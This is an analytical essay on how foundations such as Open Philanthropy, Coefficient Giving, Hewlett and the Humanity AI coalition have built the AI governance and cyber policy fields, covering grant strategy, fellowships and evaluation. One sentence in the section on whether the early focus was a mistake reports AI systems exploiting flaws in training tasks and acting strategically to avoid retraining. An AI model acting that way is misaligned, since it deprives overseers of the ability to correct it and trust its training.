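By 2026 the funder could be much more specific about what it wanted. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed on 25 January, invited proposals on six subjects:

- technical AI governance, such as tests of what a model can do, security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ways to monitor the computing power used in AI
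- government policy proposals, in enough detail for policymakers to debate and carry out
- policies for the companies building the most advanced models, such as outside audits, incident reporting and commitments to act if a model becomes dangerous enough
- international governance, including cooperation between the most important states
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis, such as forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and studies of how it could cause harm

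It would not fund AI governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks, and it redirected proposals that fitted one of its other AI calls. A study of racial bias in hiring software would presumably have failed the relevance requirement, but a study of how outside auditors could examine a company's most powerful model would have met it, even if the same methods later helped to detect bias.

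Applicants first had to show a theory of change, a good track record and sound strategic judgement. Those who got further also had to show that their costs were reasonable and that they understood what could go wrong. New grantees usually started with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Familiarity with Coefficient Giving's thinking about AI would probably help an applicant, although the funder expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

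Most of these requirements are common in strategic philanthropy. Foundations like Walton routinely ask applicants for a theory of change. But Hewlett let its cyber grantees argue for whatever policy they liked, while Coefficient Giving required a plausible connection to one outcome, reducing catastrophic risk.

Coefficient Giving expected its AI governance funding to keep growing after the call closed. It wanted staff to spend less time on incoming proposals and more on finding important gaps themselves. That may well be a better use of their time, but it also gives more weight to the staff's own view of the problem. An open call can bring in a good idea that nobody at the funder has had.

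### When every grant rests on one assumption

Defining a young field narrowly risks committing it to one problem or one set of assumptions before anyone has tested the alternatives.

Take the earlier portfolio of 22 independent grants, each with a 10 percent chance of success, which had a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. Now suppose that all 22 depend on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each grant succeeds 20 percent of the time. If it is false, they all fail. Each grant still has a 10 percent chance overall, so someone assessing them one at a time would notice nothing different. But the chance of at least one hit is now:

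0.5 × (1 − 0.8^22) = 0.496

The chance of at least one hit is about 50 percent, down from 90. More grants would barely help, because even a thousand based on the same assumption would all fail half the time. A better solution is to base 11 of the grants on a rival assumption that is true whenever the first is false. Whichever assumption is true, 11 grants then each have a 20 percent chance of success, and the chance of at least one hit rises back to about 91 percent.

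The expected number of hits is 2.2 in all three cases, so a funder that cares only about expected value and values every hit equally has no reason to prefer the broader portfolio. One reason to prefer breadth is that the first hit may be worth much more than the second, for example if a field needs just one good policy or one excellent institution to get going. Another is that if the main assumption turns out to be false, a young field needs people who are already working on the alternative.

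A narrow focus can also have the higher expected value. If the concentrated grants address a neglected problem and each hit is worth three times as much as usual, their expected value equals 6.6 ordinary hits. The funder still has a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. Whether the higher expected value justifies that risk depends on whether hits in the neglected area really are worth three times as much, and the optimizer's curse makes such estimates unreliable.

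Open Philanthropy's real portfolio was less concentrated than the one in the illustration. Its grants assumed, among other things, that transformative AI might arrive within a few decades and that people could do something useful about it beforehand. Open Philanthropy wasn't very confident about the timing, and in 2016 it estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

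Open Philanthropy also paid people who disagreed with it. Berger and Oehlsen mention two research groups it funded that reached opposite conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons. One found that the models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, at the think tank RAND, found that the models did not substantially increase the risk of an attack, although the two studies examined somewhat different conditions. In a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, Open Philanthropy gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged those views.

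That safeguard helps, but it is limited, because people who disagree about the size of a catastrophic risk can still agree that catastrophic risk is the thing to study. Good Ventures was also funding global health and other causes, so its money did not all depend on being right about AI. AI governance had far fewer other funders to fall back on. A wrong guess that was tolerable for the donors could therefore have been much worse for the field.

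### The dispute over present harms

Critics' more direct complaint was that the focus on catastrophic risk took attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this argument with three colleagues in March 2023, in response to an open letter that called for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. They said the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They blamed longtermism in particular.

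As a claim about funding, this criticism needs separate answers for attention, money and talent, because the evidence for each is different.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in survey experiments published in 2025. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

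This is good evidence that the public can worry about two things at once. It is much weaker evidence about whether issues compete when a congressional committee has time for one hearing, or when a graduate student is choosing between dissertation topics and a funder has offered to pay for one of them.

Open Philanthropy's focus on catastrophic risk probably didn't take money away from research on biased algorithms. Its staff chose AI because they thought it might pose a catastrophic risk, and without that belief they would probably have recommended more funding for global health, farm animals or pandemics instead. The complaint about money would be stronger if the early grants shaped what later donors thought AI governance was, but that would be hard to show.

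The claim about talent is more plausible. Scholarships are meant to change what people work on, and some recipients might otherwise have studied surveillance or labour law. Others would have gone to consulting firms or stayed in physics. To measure the loss, a researcher would need to compare what successful applicants did afterwards with what similar applicants did after the funder narrowly rejected them.

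There is also a conflict over policy that more money would not remove. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they often found proposed rules on smaller-scale harms too restrictive, and that they were "typically skeptical" of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks. They spoke well of proposals like California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to adopt certain safety practices. An organisation campaigning for strict rules on automated lending could reasonably see them as opponents, not just as funders with another priority.

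Supporters of the narrow focus can reply that the two kinds of work often overlap, since incident reports, independent audits and better testing help against both discrimination and disaster. They can also argue that one funder does not have to cover everything, because another foundation that thinks present harms are neglected can fund work on them, as the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund did from 2017. The second argument was less convincing when few foundations were interested in AI, but became much stronger in October 2025.

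### Humanity AI and the broader alternative

That month ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that committed $500 million over five years. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the members include Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar, Packard and MacArthur, which had helped fund the nuclear task force in 1991. Hewlett is not among them. Each member agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

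The coalition's idea of security is very different from Coefficient Giving's, with examples such as driverless cars and automated credit decisions. The coalition worries mainly about who controls the technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) described its aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over AI.

The $500 million commitment averages $100 million a year, enough to make a difference in most policy fields. It includes both grants that members make separately under the shared aims and a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. Members might have made some of the separate grants anyway, so the additional money is probably less than $500 million.

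The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations, including Gebru's institute, the AI Now Institute and the Pulitzer Center. AI Now's grant is for policy research on labour, climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center's is for training journalists. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research group Data & Society that will begin by bringing communities together in libraries. The remaining $10 million was for an open call.

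Humanity AI (2026) opened a call on 10 September for projects in which the affected communities set the agenda. Applicants could propose to shape how society governs AI, build AI on their own terms, or challenge AI that does not serve them. They needed no previous involvement with the subject, and the organisers particularly wanted people who had never thought they had a role in it. A teachers' group or a theatre could apply, though neither would have had much chance in Coefficient Giving's January call.

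Humanity AI covers more subjects than Coefficient Giving's governance programme, but it is not agnostic in the way Hewlett was. It wants communities to have more power and AI companies to have less. Its open call covers only education, labour and culture, and prioritises openly available models over closed ones where a project relies on AI. These choices are reasonable given its aims, but a researcher who thinks open models are dangerous because anyone can remove their safeguards would also find this field narrow.

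### Whether the early focus was a mistake

The objection that Open Philanthropy was building a field around something that might never happen was fair in 2016, but events have made it much weaker. Berger and Oehlsen recalled that a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 had once felt like a very bold estimate. When they wrote in 2025, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in June 2033. AI systems had already exploited flaws in their training tasks and acted strategically to avoid retraining. In February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had said that their models were approaching the point where they could help someone design a biological weapon.

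Berger and Oehlsen had an obvious interest in showing that their organisation had been right. But Hewlett, which had never built a programme around transformative AI, has also moved towards the problem with its new initiative on emerging technology. It still prefers near-term work with an empirical basis, so it has not fully adopted Open Philanthropy's approach.

These developments support the choice of subject, but they are much weaker evidence that the grants reduced the risk, because a funder can correctly predict a danger and still support policies that make it worse. The same progress in AI has also made the subjects outside Open Philanthropy's definition more important. If AI transforms the economy, for example, the future of work will matter at least as much as it did in 2016.

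Coefficient Giving has since begun to fund some of this work through a different programme. According to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026), it offered $10 million to $30 million in 2026 for projects to improve health and economic outcomes in a world that transformative AI might reshape. Grants could range from $100,000 or less to $10 million and could pay for research, new institutions or policy work. The funding is still premised on transformative AI, but applicants no longer have to be trying to prevent a catastrophe.

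## Choosing people, institutions and grant terms

Coefficient Giving's call that closed in January 2026 began by asking applicants for a theory of change. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky had recommended starting with the person. His ideal grant begins with a staff member who knows a cause deeply and is excited about someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. The idea at first sounds strange or even unattractive to Karnofsky, but when he asks what could go wrong, the staff member has already thought about it. Open Philanthropy then makes the grant with few or no conditions.

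Hewlett put most of its first cyber money into three universities. Two years later, the consultants it hired to review the work reported that much smaller grants seemed to be achieving as much, and that nearly everyone they interviewed thought highly of fellowships.

### Karnofsky's working principles

Karnofsky thought that if a project looks exciting to a funder with only a superficial knowledge of the subject, other funders have probably noticed it too. They may pay for it anyway, or they may have turned it down for good reasons. To find good projects that others have missed, a funder has to learn the subject thoroughly or build trust with someone who has. Open Philanthropy mostly did this by choosing focus areas and hiring a specialist for each. Where it had no specialist, it asked a generalist to spend a great deal of time on the cause.

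He also wanted staff to know the other funders in a field, and to hesitate before paying for anything that suited one of them. He was wary of ideas that matched conventional wisdom or served a rich interest group, because such ideas should already have found money easily. This advice would have ruled out little in AI governance in 2015, when the field had hardly any other funders.

Karnofsky preferred few decision-makers because he expected a large group with different views to compromise on defensible decisions and rarely back anything extraordinary. Suppose an informed decision-maker has a 40 percent chance of approving an unusual proposal and a 90 percent chance of approving a conventional one. With one decision-maker, the conventional proposal is a little over twice as likely to be approved. If three people judge independently and each has a veto, the chances fall to 0.4³ and 0.9³, or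 about 6 percent and 73 percent, which makes the conventional proposal more than eleven times as likely to be approved.

Those vetoes would also stop most of the unusual proposals that deserve to fail. A hits-based funder knowingly gives up that protection.

The same reasoning led Karnofsky to favour grants with few conditions. A good grantee usually knows more about the work than the program officer, who knows more than the people approving the grant, so he wanted grantees to make more of the decisions. He would rather support a strong leader without conditions than pay an unremarkable organisation to carry out a plan the funder liked.

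This approach depends heavily on the funder's judgement of people, which is hard for anyone else to check. Karnofsky asked staff many questions about their reasoning, but he never required them to explain all of it and planned to ask less as trust grew. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because a funder that backs the most impressive person it has met has probably overrated that person. A long record in several jobs reduces this problem, but few people in young fields have one.

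### The Technology Policy Fellowship

In 2021 Open Philanthropy set up the Technology Policy Fellowship, which chose people before anyone knew exactly what they would work on. It would train people with an interest or expertise in AI, biosecurity or related technologies, help them find a federal agency, congressional office or think tank in Washington to host them, and pay them to work there. Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to have no policy experience, so it designed the programme to teach them.

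Applicants had until 15 September 2021 to send a CV and several short pieces of writing. Outside advisers helped to review them, and Open Philanthropy planned to select the cohort by the end of the year. Selected applicants then went through three stages:

- **Training.** Those heading for think tanks or federal agencies spent about seven hours a week for eight weeks on remote classes and reading, plus a weekend in Washington, so they could keep their jobs or continue their degrees. Those heading for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks, with pay.
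- **Matching.** Staff suggested hosts, introduced applicants to hiring managers, commented on writing samples and coached them for interviews. Applicants had two months to find a host, or three weeks on the congressional track. Anyone who failed had to leave the programme.
- **Placement.** Fellows worked full-time for 12 months, or six months for junior fellows at think tanks. They could renew once for the same period if the host and Open Philanthropy agreed.

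The matching stage gave the funder a second opinion on each fellow, because a host also had to accept them, whereas a general-support grant needs only the funder's approval. It was probably not a demanding test, since the host was getting a full-time worker whose salary somebody else would pay. Open Philanthropy expected plenty of demand from hosts, based on two older programmes. TechCongress received seven placement offers per fellow in 2020, and in 2019 the American Association for the Advancement of Science had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows.

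Open Philanthropy chose 15 people for the first class, ten to work on AI and five on biosecurity. Max Katz, a physicist who had worked at the chip company Nvidia helping the Department of Energy use its supercomputers, went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where his work included supporting the Senate AI Caucus. Lisa Einstein, who had studied computer science and international policy at Stanford, went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Only five of the 15 started in government, three in federal agencies and two in Congress. The other ten went to think tanks and similar organisations, where they could publish and brief officials but did not help run agencies or draft bills from inside government.

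According to Open Philanthropy, the first cohort cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the award to January 2022. The total includes grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the programme, so the fellows received less than this.

Open Philanthropy considered applicants' priorities as well as their ability. The recruiting post *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* described the aim as growing the community of people who worked on both US policy and the funder's longtermist priorities. In a forum comment, the fellowship's organisers said they were "particularly excited" to support fellows who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on long-term implications. They presented this as a difference from TechCongress and the older science fellowships, which their programme otherwise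 closely resembled.

This preference does not seem to have been a requirement. Michael Yang, a member of the first class, had researched algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology. Still, a brilliant engineer with no interest in the long-term effects of AI would probably have had a better chance at TechCongress.

### The Horizon Institute

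The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, now runs a very similar fellowship. Open Philanthropy was its initial funder, according to an early profile in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Horizon took applications until 30 August 2026 for fellows who will start work in 2027. It selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and plans to make most of its offers by the end of November.

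The training will run from January to March 2027. It consists of ten weeks of part-time remote classes, according to a listing at Rutgers, and ends with a weekend in Washington. Fellows then have April and May to find a host. They choose which organisations to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Once they start, Horizon pays them but the host directs their work.

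Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $78,000 a year for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows, and $190,000 or more for senior fellows. The senior level, for people with about 12 or more years of experience, is new this year. Every fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A mid-level fellow costs up to about $153,000 for a year, excluding what Horizon spends on selection and training. Horizon also has an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which skips the long preparation and places people with policy experience in federal agencies as soon as possible.

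The programme has more than 100 current and former fellows. Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host, and that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs, including at the State Department and the Department of War. These figures come from a recruiting notice and, even if accurate, do not measure how much difference the fellowship made. Applicants usually want a policy career already, and some would have found one through TechCongress or by applying for jobs. The effect may be larger for engineers and biologists who had never worked in government than for applicants who already had Washington contacts.

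Horizon has raised money from other sources, though its tax filings do not show who gave much of it. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles those filings, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let individuals give without being named in the recipient's filings. The Packard Foundation, later a member of Humanity AI, gave $75,000. Horizon's annual expenses have reached $5.2 million, according to Grantable, so the 2024 grants would have covered about two years of costs.

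### Gifts to RAND and the limits of "talent-first"

Open Philanthropy came closest to Karnofsky's ideal at RAND, a large research institute in California. Jason Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022. He had previously led White House policy on technology and national security and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (RAND, 2022). Open Philanthropy had funded the centre, so it had already seen him build an institution.

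In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his past work and thought RAND was well placed to use the money. Matheny decided to start a technology policy training programme and a fund for research on questions where policymakers needed information (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation*).

More gifts followed on the same terms. Good Ventures lists $10.5 million in October 2023, which Matheny divided among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. It also lists two later gifts of $2.5 million each, in April 2024 and May 2025. Matheny allocated another $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. With the earlier gift, these four bring the total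 to $27 million. Open Philanthropy also supported RAND in July 2024.

Open Philanthropy's funding was about as unrestricted as a grant to a policy institute can be, but giving it in instalments left the funder some control. It could see what Matheny did with $5.5 million before it offered him $10.5 million. It also did not need to require a training programme or research on emerging technology, because Matheny already considered both important. The press later criticised the arrangement and the placement of fellows in government. A recipient who hopes for another grant may also try to please the funder without being told to, and an outsider cannot tell from a contract with no conditions whether that has happened.

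Most recipients got less freedom than Matheny. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended about $11.5 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on standards, computing power and international governance. Good Ventures classifies the grant as general support (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*). By contrast, Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $863,143 for one project, a benchmark led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to measure how well AI can do AI research. Narayanan's reputation presumably mattered, but Princeton could not spend the money on other work.

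If "talent-first" means choosing a person before a plan, it describes the fellowships and the RAND gifts well. It describes general support less well, because an organisation with a track record has usually shown what sort of plan it will follow. It hardly describes project grants or the 2026 call, whose applicants had to explain how their work would reduce catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy always chose the problem before the person.

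### Hewlett's anchor grants

Hewlett began its cyber programme with anchor grants of $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Universities appealed to Hewlett, which did not intend to stay in the field, because they can keep training students and employing professors long after a foundation leaves. A successful university centre can produce new graduates every year, whereas a fellow may change jobs after a year.

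The three grants made up about 70 percent of everything Hewlett had approved for the programme by late 2016. Their terms were also fairly generous, since Hewlett let the universities set their own research agendas and make smaller grants. Hewlett trusted institutions, whereas Karnofsky would have looked for outstanding individuals.

The other 30 percent paid for spread bets, which were many smaller grants to think tanks such as New America and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), advocacy groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and other university centres. Hewlett also paid for at least one fellowship, for a Stanford technologist to work in a federal agency.

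### The 2016 evaluation

Hewlett hired the consultancy Camber Collective to judge whether these grants were building a network of experts who could inform policy. Camber reported its findings in the Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016). Camber's staff spent more than 40 hours interviewing over 30 people, about half of them Hewlett grantees. They also read grant documents, mapped the network and studied ten earlier attempts to build fields or networks, including the conservative legal movement.

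Camber's evaluation relied heavily on opinion because there was little written evidence about results. Nearly half of the grants that were mainly for network building were less than a year old, and half had not produced a written report. Camber promised interviewees confidentiality, which probably made them more candid, but program officer Eli Sugarman had helped draw up an early list of whom to interview. Many of the people on that list had a financial interest in where Hewlett's money went next.

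#### Fellowships

Almost all interviewees liked fellowships and other exchanges that brought outside experts into government. Former officials said they had almost no time to read papers from outside, and when they needed advice, they phoned someone they trusted. A fellow could become one of those people, and could go back to a university or company with a much better idea of how officials make decisions. One interviewee with senior White House experience would have spent the next dollar on "curated fellowships".

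Camber's main example was Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford technologist whom Hewlett funded to spend 18 months in the enforcement division of the Federal Communications Commission. Mayer believed he was having more impact there than before, and his Stanford colleagues and other experts called the fellowship transformative. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and Mayer was assessing his own impact.

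Some interviewees feared that hosts would co-opt the fellows, though supporters of fellowships thought careful selection and a good agreement with the host could reduce that risk. More doubted that a few isolated fellows could change policymaking, and argued that fellowships should last at least 18 months and place fellows in groups. Camber suggested a cohort of about 20.

A cohort that size would cost about $3.8 million at the rate Open Philanthropy later paid per fellow, roughly a quarter of one anchor grant. Its first class had 15 fellows, close to the suggested size, but placements lasted a year or less unless renewed, and two-thirds were outside government.

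Nearly all interviewees also thought it was easier to teach policy to technical people than to teach technical subjects to policy people. Open Philanthropy made a similar bet by letting people with no policy experience apply for its fellowship.

#### Mid-sized grants and universities

Camber thought mid-sized grants were producing results faster than the largest ones. Its favourite example was a group that Jonathan Zittrain and Bruce Schneier convened at Harvard's Berkman Center, with members from universities, think tanks, companies, advocacy groups, the media and the intelligence agencies. The group met in person for seven or eight hours at a time and wrote a report called *Don't Panic*, which led to media coverage and testimony in Congress. Camber put the grant at $380,000 in one place and about $500,000 in another. Even at the higher figure, Hewlett could have funded 30 such projects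 with the money from one anchor grant.

Thirty such grants would not necessarily have worked. Camber singled out the Berkman project after it had succeeded, and the project's two conveners were already among the best-known experts in the field. Short grants are also designed to produce results sooner. *Keys Under Doormats*, a report that Camber praised as another policy success, came from MIT, an anchor university. Camber was therefore cautious, and suspected that the problem was less Hewlett's choice of universities than whether any institution could absorb an eight-figure grant so early in the life of a field.

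Interviewees were harsher about universities in general. Over half, including many academics, had some doubts about giving so much of the money to academia. They complained that scholars chose topics of little use to policymakers, worked slowly and rarely built relationships in Washington. Every former policymaker Camber interviewed had serious doubts about the usefulness of most academic cyber research. But only six interviewees came from government policymaking, plus two from the military or intelligence agencies, so "every" probably means a handful of people.

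One expert's account of his career is more worrying for a field builder. He worked at an anchor university and was widely respected, but he could not get tenure because no department covered his mix of subjects, and he said he would never recommend his career to a student. If young researchers cannot make a living from interdisciplinary work, a foundation can fund many good papers and still leave few people in the field when its funding ends. The anchor grants might eventually fix this by creating new posts and departments, but two years was too short to tell.

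Camber suggested that Hewlett take a more active role at the universities, for example by requiring them to spend a set share on partnerships with outside organisations. It also raised the possibility of shaping their leadership teams and research agendas, which it admitted would be controversial. That would have moved Hewlett well away from Karnofsky's advice. One academic found a cheaper remedy by inviting a senior official from the Federal Communications Commission to campus. The official listened to scholars discuss ten issues, then told them what her team was struggling with. The visit cost about $5,000 and led to more useful research.

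#### Money spread too thin

Three universities received 70 percent of the money, and Camber also found that Hewlett had spread the rest too thinly among many organisations. Some effective grantees told Camber that they were taking money from their other programmes to keep their cyber work going and could not do so for much longer. Other funders had been slow to appear. Hewlett increased the programme's annual budget that November, but Camber was not sure it would be enough.

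Grantees also wanted money they could use quickly. Opportunities to influence cyber policy often came without warning, as when Apple and the FBI clashed over encryption, and could pass before a foundation had considered a new proposal. One advocate estimated that her organisation spent nearly 80 percent of its time creating or using such opportunities. Camber suggested that Hewlett keep a reserve for these opportunities or put more flexible money into its grants. General support serves the same purpose, because a grantee can move staff to an urgent issue without asking the funder. This argument for flexible grants is more practical than Karnofsky's, and it doesn't depend on finding an exceptional leader.

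#### A network that leaned left

People in Washington saw many of the leading experts, including most of those Hewlett funded, as left of centre. Right-of-centre interviewees said that *Keys Under Doormats* had barely reached conservative policymakers, who thought its authors and MIT were biased. Camber finished its work in November 2016, just as Republicans won the presidency and kept Congress. It urged Hewlett to speed up its support for credible right-of-centre organisations.

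This finding complicates the case for funding people. If officials rely on friends for advice, paying experts to make friends in government will work, but only with officials willing to trust them. Such grants can also help people who are already well connected. Camber repeatedly heard that a small group of famous experts advised on everything, including issues they knew little about, while better-qualified people could not get a hearing. One interviewee warned that Hewlett's grants might damage the field by supporting people with more influence than expertise. Camber took the risk seriously but thought Hewlett was striking the right balance at the time.

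Sugarman was himself well connected in this network. Grantees praised him for constantly introducing experts to one another, and one found it hard to keep up with all the introductions. Their praise is weaker evidence because he was responsible for their grants, but it suggests that a program officer in a small field can be useful in ways that do not show up in the grants budget.

### Fewer and larger grants after 2017

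After 2017, Hewlett moved from spreading its money across many grants to making fewer, larger and more flexible ones. Camber's evaluation probably had some influence, since Camber had encouraged further consolidation in the 2017 grant cycle and more money for the grantees with the best records. Camber had also been wary of very large grants, however, and Hewlett did not follow its advice in every respect. An organisation that has outgrown a small grant may be able to use a bigger one well, even if a new centre would struggle to spend $15 million.

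The two funders' practices had converged more than one would expect from their theories. Hewlett's evaluators recommended placing groups of fellows in government nearly five years before Open Philanthropy advertised its own fellowship. They reached the idea through a standard procedure of strategic philanthropy, in which a funder states its hypotheses and pays outsiders to test them. Hewlett asked Camber to examine four hypotheses, including that experts from different communities would collaborate better after working in each other's institutions. Karnofsky had started instead from the belief that a funder should find excellent people and let them decide.

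The funders still wanted different things from those people. Camber advised the Hewlett Foundation to stay neutral on policy for the time being and to look for experts whom conservatives would trust. Open Philanthropy's organisers preferred fellows who already shared its view of which problems mattered most. Those fellows needed less direction but were also less likely to tell the funder it had chosen the wrong problem.

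## Tracking progress and telling it from hype

In November 2017 Hewlett's board renewed the Cyber Initiative a year earlier than planned, with $10 million a year for grants through 2023. The foundation explained that large security breaches and growing threats to democratic institutions in several Western countries had made the subject more prominent. The same events presumably drew students, journalists and officials to it, so any later growth in the field may have come from the news as well as the grants.

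When the programme closed, Hewlett Foundation staff asked in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* whether their grants had created the growing interest in cyber policy or merely benefited from it, and answered that they had done both. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the grants caused a tenth of the growth or most of it.

### Hewlett's four stages

The Hewlett Foundation's 2016 staff handbook, *A Practical Guide to Outcome-Focused Philanthropy*, divides the life of a strategy into four stages. At origination, staff define the problem, choose the outcomes they want and plan how to evaluate the work. During implementation, they make grants and check progress. At a refresh, which most strategies reach about every five years, they revise the plan. At exit, they commission an evaluation so that others can learn from the strategy.

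The Cyber Initiative started two years before the handbook appeared, but it went through much the same stages fairly quickly. The board considered a refined strategy in November 2015, consultants evaluated the network-building grants in 2016, and the renewal followed a year later.

Between these points, staff track progress with implementation markers. The Hewlett Foundation counts outside events as markers as well as its own activities, which is sensible because a field grows mostly outside the foundation. But staff would record progress when a government department opened a cyber policy office, even if it did so because hackers had just stolen its personnel files and no one there had read a grantee's work.

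Evaluation is supposed to find out why a change happened. *Evaluation Principles and Practices* (Twersky, Arbreton and Trivedi, 2019) sets out Hewlett's rules: outsiders do the work, every strategy should begin at least a partial evaluation within three years, and programmes should spend 1.5 to 2 percent of their grant budgets on evaluation. For the renewed cyber programme, that would have been $150,000 to $200,000 a year, which would pay for a good set of interviews but probably not for tracking the careers of hundreds of people, including those who never received a grant.

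Hewlett had learned from experience why an evaluation needs a baseline, a record of how things stood before the grants. Since 2004 it had made small grants to improve its grantees' planning, fundraising and boards. When evaluators first examined this work in 2014, they could confirm that grantees had produced the plans and campaigns they promised, but couldn't tell whether the organisations were healthier in the longer term, because nobody had collected the data consistently.

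Hewlett also reviewed its evaluations in 2017 and found that they needed sharper questions and more sources of comparison. Twersky and colleagues advise staff to ask in advance what evidence would change their minds. If no evidence would, or if getting that evidence would cost too much, they suggest reconsidering whether to do the evaluation at all.

### Markers that can show failure

The Cyber Initiative's strategy had five outcomes and nine implementation markers, but no numerical targets. The 2017 renewal called for core institutions with "sufficient depth of expertise" without defining "sufficient". Hewlett did set a numerical target for its Deeper Learning programme, which aimed for American schools to teach higher-order skills to 8 million students, about 15 percent of public school pupils, by 2017. A total of 5 million would clearly have missed that target.

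Hewlett had a decent reason not to set numerical targets for its cyber policy grants. Nobody knew how many experts the field needed, and an invented target might have encouraged grantees to produce whatever was easiest to count. The disadvantage is that without a target, any movement in the desired direction can look like success, and a field in the news will usually move that way anyway. Three of the changes Hewlett hoped for differ a good deal in how easily someone could have detected failure.

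Whether other funders joined was a fairly good test of progress. Cyber attacks were already a serious public problem by 2016, yet the consultants who evaluated the programme that year found that other foundations had been slow to join. Hewlett could see this bad sign early enough to respond.

Progress in media coverage was harder to assess. Hewlett wanted experts to explain cyber policy to the public, and it paid scholars at George Washington University to study how coverage changed over the programme's life. The number of articles was almost bound to rise during a decade of large breaches. The share of articles quoting an independent expert, rather than an official or a company selling security software, would be a much better measure because it could have fallen.

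Hewlett gave three universities $45 million, which was bound to produce some students, so counting graduates could hardly have revealed a failure. A more demanding measure would be how many graduates took policy jobs and still had them several years later.

Meeting a marker is weaker evidence that a programme works in a boom than in a quiet period. Suppose a funder thinks its programme has a 50 percent chance of working, and that a working programme would meet a particular marker 90 percent of the time. In a quiet period, the field would meet the marker only 20 percent of the time if the programme were useless, so meeting it should raise the funder's confidence to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. In a boom, the field might meet the same marker 80 percent of the time with a useless programme, so the funder's confidence should rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent.

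Staff can't know these percentages exactly, but before adopting a marker, they can ask how likely the field would be to meet it without their grants.

### What Open Philanthropy measured and published

Open Philanthropy's early reviews relied less on markers. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky quoted the goals he had published a year earlier and reported what had happened to each. He acknowledged that the organisation had not yet finished separating from GiveWell or published a planned summary of philanthropy's past successes.

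Most of the goals, however, concerned Open Philanthropy's own activity. It had hoped to recommend at least $10 million in criminal justice grants and recommended about $20 million. For AI, it had planned to spend staff time on the subject and prepare for later grants. It had also said it might or might not recommend a large amount, a goal that almost any result would have met. It recommended about $11 million, including $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Karnofsky wrote that he could not yet point to any "tangible impact" from the AI work.

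Karnofsky's most developed claim of impact came from criminal justice. Illinois had passed a bill that one grantee, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, expected to reduce the state's prison population by about 3,000. He understood that the group had developed the strategy for the bill and worked closely with the legislator championing it. Open Philanthropy had provided 54 percent of the group's income that year, and he thought the Illinois work would probably not have happened without that money.

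This is a proper argument about the counterfactual, because a sceptic can see which steps to dispute. For example, the estimate of 3,000 came from the grantee, and the legislator might have found help elsewhere. Karnofsky also mentioned cases of possible impact that were "best not to share publicly". That is understandable, since a legislator may not want voters to know that a foundation's grantee helped to plan a bill, but it means outsiders cannot check those cases.

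Open Philanthropy's staff include probabilities in their internal write-ups, so colleagues can check later whether events called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. This helps guard against wishful thinking, but it doesn't show whether a grant caused the outcome. A program officer who predicted in mid-2022 that an AI think tank would double its staff by 2024 might have been right only because ChatGPT made the subject popular.

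Open Philanthropy also reviews past grants and has surveyed people in the field about what drew them to it. Surveys can reveal influences that a head-count would miss, such as a course or a conversation that changed someone's career. But people who tried the subject and left are much less likely to answer, and a respondent who credits one fellowship might otherwise have entered the field through another.

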